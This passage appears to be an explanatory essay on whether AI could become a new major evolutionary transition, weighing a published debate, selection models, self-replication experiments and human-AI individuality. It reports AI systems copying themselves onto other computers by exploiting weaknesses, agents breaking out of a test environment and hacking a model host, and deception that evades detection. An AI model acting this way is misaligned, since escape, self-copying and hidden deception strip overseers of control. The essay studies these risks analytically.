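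The two sides also disagree about what counts as breeding. Anyone can download and modify an open-weights model, whose developer has published its parameters. Müller and colleagues say that selection by so many people looks more like ecology than husbandry. A social media company may favour whichever version keeps users online longest, while criminals favour the one that works best for attacks. Boudry replies that a malicious user who breeds a harmful AI is still a breeder, and that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose aims differed and who often selected without realising it.

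Boudry is right that a population isn't wild just because it has many breeders. But people can select for traits they don't want. If users keep choosing the most engaging chatbot, they may end up with the one that manipulates them best. It is more useful to ask whether people could stop the copying if they decided to. They could with a commercial chatbot on one company's computers, but it would be much harder with a model that thousands of people had downloaded, and harder still with one that copied itself.

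In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can fail, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, but a million uses would produce about 100 failures on average. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that testing has this limit but notes that dog breeders also selected for behaviour without understanding its genetic basis. Unlike a dangerous puppy, however, a dangerous AI system can be copied a million times overnight.

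They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deceptive abilities could give AI leverage over people and eventually help it to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry thinks current language models only imitate deceptive people in their training text, and that deception would evolve only if deceptive systems left more descendants than honest ones, whereas developers retrain systems that deceive. His argument applies to deception that developers detect, but selecting against it could also favour deception that is harder to notice, so better tests matter as much as the intention to remove it.

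### Whether imperfect control would be enough

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI must be complete.

An example shows when this would be true. Suppose each copy of a rogue program makes 20 new copies and then stops working. Security software removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a resistant variant. An ordinary copy therefore leaves 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 surviving copies on average, and a resistant one leaves 20 × 0.1 = 2. If there are 10 million ordinary copies and 10 resistant ones at the start, there will be about 640 of each after six generations, and resistant copies will outnumber ordinary ones after that.

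If each copy made only five new ones, the resistant variant would leave 0.5 descendants on average and die out too, unless it became more resistant first. Imperfect control can therefore work if it removes even the most resistant variants faster than they multiply. AI makes this harder because programs can copy themselves quickly and might redesign themselves in response to attempts to control them.

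Boudry expects self-replicating AI to appear in the wild eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. He compares it to computer viruses, some of which can change their own code. Self-copying and variation have not been enough to make these viruses a major transition. Defenders have fought them for decades without either side winning permanently, and Boudry expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down AI that misbehaves. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so his dispute with Müller and colleagues is mainly about how near the danger is and how much harm it could do.

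### What current systems can do

Müller and colleagues cite two experiments on self-copying. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit instructions. Air and colleagues (2026) reported that language models could copy themselves onto other computers by exploiting weaknesses in those computers. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but they think it opens a path to the ecosystem scenario.

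Their article in April had been more cautious. The Brighter Side of News reports that it described no known agent as capable of full self-replication. The experiment with weaknesses in other computers came later, which may explain part of the difference. The rest may depend on what counts as replication, since it is easier for a model to copy its files to another machine than to keep obtaining computers and electricity after its owners try to shut it down.

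Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a more precise test. They want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, and they list five properties to check. Each has at least a partial example today:

| Property | Current example |
|---|---|
| Makes new copies or instances of itself | Models copied themselves to other computers in experiments |
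| Keeps changes that later versions can inherit | Developers retain improved parameters, prompts and code |
| Produces variation | The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code of its agents |
| Faces selection | Tests, customers and markets favour some versions over others |
| Can act on its environment | Agents use browsers, other software and remote computers |

These examples come from different systems, and people still control part of the cycle in each. Evolution outside human control would need a single population with all of these properties. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents depend on the experimenters for computers and tests. In the self-copying experiments, the models reproduced, but their copies did not change and so could not adapt.

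Other systems combine several of the properties. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. This is closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution, but it would become inheritance if new agents started with the revised material. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that evolved prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did not change the model itself.

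In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay called their tactics functional self-preservation and replication. The incident weakens the claim that AI is under complete control, but it doesn't show that the agents were evolving. For that, agents that were better at avoiding detection would have had to leave modified successors that inherited the advantage, over many generations.

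### One individual made of humans and AI

AI might also take part in a transition without becoming a rival population. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that people and AI could come to depend on each other so much that natural selection would act on the combination. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) compares this to the origin of the eukaryotic cell. Humans would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information.

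Rainey and Hochberg point to signs that this process may have begun. AI already influences people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. People also train AI on their behavior, and its output then changes how they behave. As people rely more on AI for memory and decisions, they may find it harder to manage without it.

These are signs of dependence, which is only part of what makes an individual. Most people would starve without farming, but people and their farms do not produce offspring as a unit. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) similarly distinguishes a new way to store and transmit information from a new, higher-level unit of selection.

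Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out how such a unit could arise within one lineage, whereas the eukaryotic cell arose from two. The lineage produces something new, which then becomes a regular part of how parents produce offspring. Most new products never become separate units of evolution in this way. A duplicated gene, for instance, can change an organism greatly but remains part of it.

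Transmissible cancers show that something produced within a body can start its own lineage. Tumour cells from dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have spread to other animals and evolved for many generations. These cancers are a biological counterpart of AI that has gone feral, because they came from the animals they now live on as parasites. In experiments with microbes, however, mutant cells that exploited simple groups sometimes came to start new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new bodies. A lineage that begins as an exploiter can therefore become part of how a larger individual reproduces.

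Rainey describes three roles AI might play. It could remain shared infrastructure that affects human evolution without reproducing. It could form replicating lineages that enter partnerships with people, as bacteria did with the ancestors of eukaryotes. Or it could pass from parents to children as part of human development, for example if each child grew up with a copy of a parent's AI assistant.

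Current language models broadly fit the description of shared infrastructure. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but Rainey calls this "persistence without descent". He says such systems can change selection on humans without making humans and AI reproduce as a unit. By his account, then, today's AI has not brought about a transition in individuality.

A shared system also gives selection little to work with, because families that use the same AI do not differ in it. Selection on combinations of humans and AI would require different families to have different AI and to pass it on reliably. If a fraction v of children receive their parents' AI, the chance that it stays in a line of descent for n generations is

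vⁿ.

When v is 0.9, about 35% of lines keep the same AI for ten generations, compared with 0.1% when v is 0.5. The AI could change along the way, as genes do, but it would have to descend from the parents' version rather than from the newest product.

This process would be slow even with reliable inheritance, because it would move at the pace of human generations. A combination with a 10% advantage would need about 90 generations, or 2,300 years, to grow from 1% to 99% of the population, according to the formula for the spread of an advantageous gene. Developers replace their models much more often than that. The proposal therefore gives little reason to expect a transition in individuality this century, although people could become dependent on AI much sooner.

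### How the proposals meet the criteria

The answers depend on whether AI reproduces and whether people reproduce with it:

| Proposal | New inheritance system? | New unit of reproduction? | Loss of independent reproduction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic storage | Partly: very accurate copying, mostly of human language and other human products | No | No |
| AI under human breeders | Partly: later versions inherit learned changes | No: people choose what to copy | No |
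| Self-replicating AI in an open environment | Yes, if its changes are heritable | Yes | Only if separate systems merge and can no longer reproduce alone |
| AI as shared infrastructure | Partly: updates accumulate | No | No |
| AI that reproduces with humans | Yes | Yes | Only if neither can reproduce without the other |

Self-replicating AI would be an odd addition to Szathmáry's list of major transitions. A wild population of AI would be a new kind of replicator, formed without independent individuals joining together. It would therefore resemble the origin of the first replicators, which he leaves out, more than the later transitions. It would meet the information criterion but not necessarily the individuality criterion.

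AI could still have very large effects. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues compare it to cyanobacteria, whose oxygen made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. Photosynthesis is not on the 1995 list despite these effects, so the harm or benefit AI brings is a poor guide to whether it belongs there.

The strongest case today for a new transition is a change in inheritance, because software and AI models can pass on information that no person has read or understood. Whether this is a new transition or a late phase of language depends on how much people remain involved in passing that information on. Showing that a new unit of reproduction has emerged would take more specific evidence, such as AI lineages that kept reproducing and changing after their developers tried to withdraw them, or families that could no longer raise children without the AI they had inherited.
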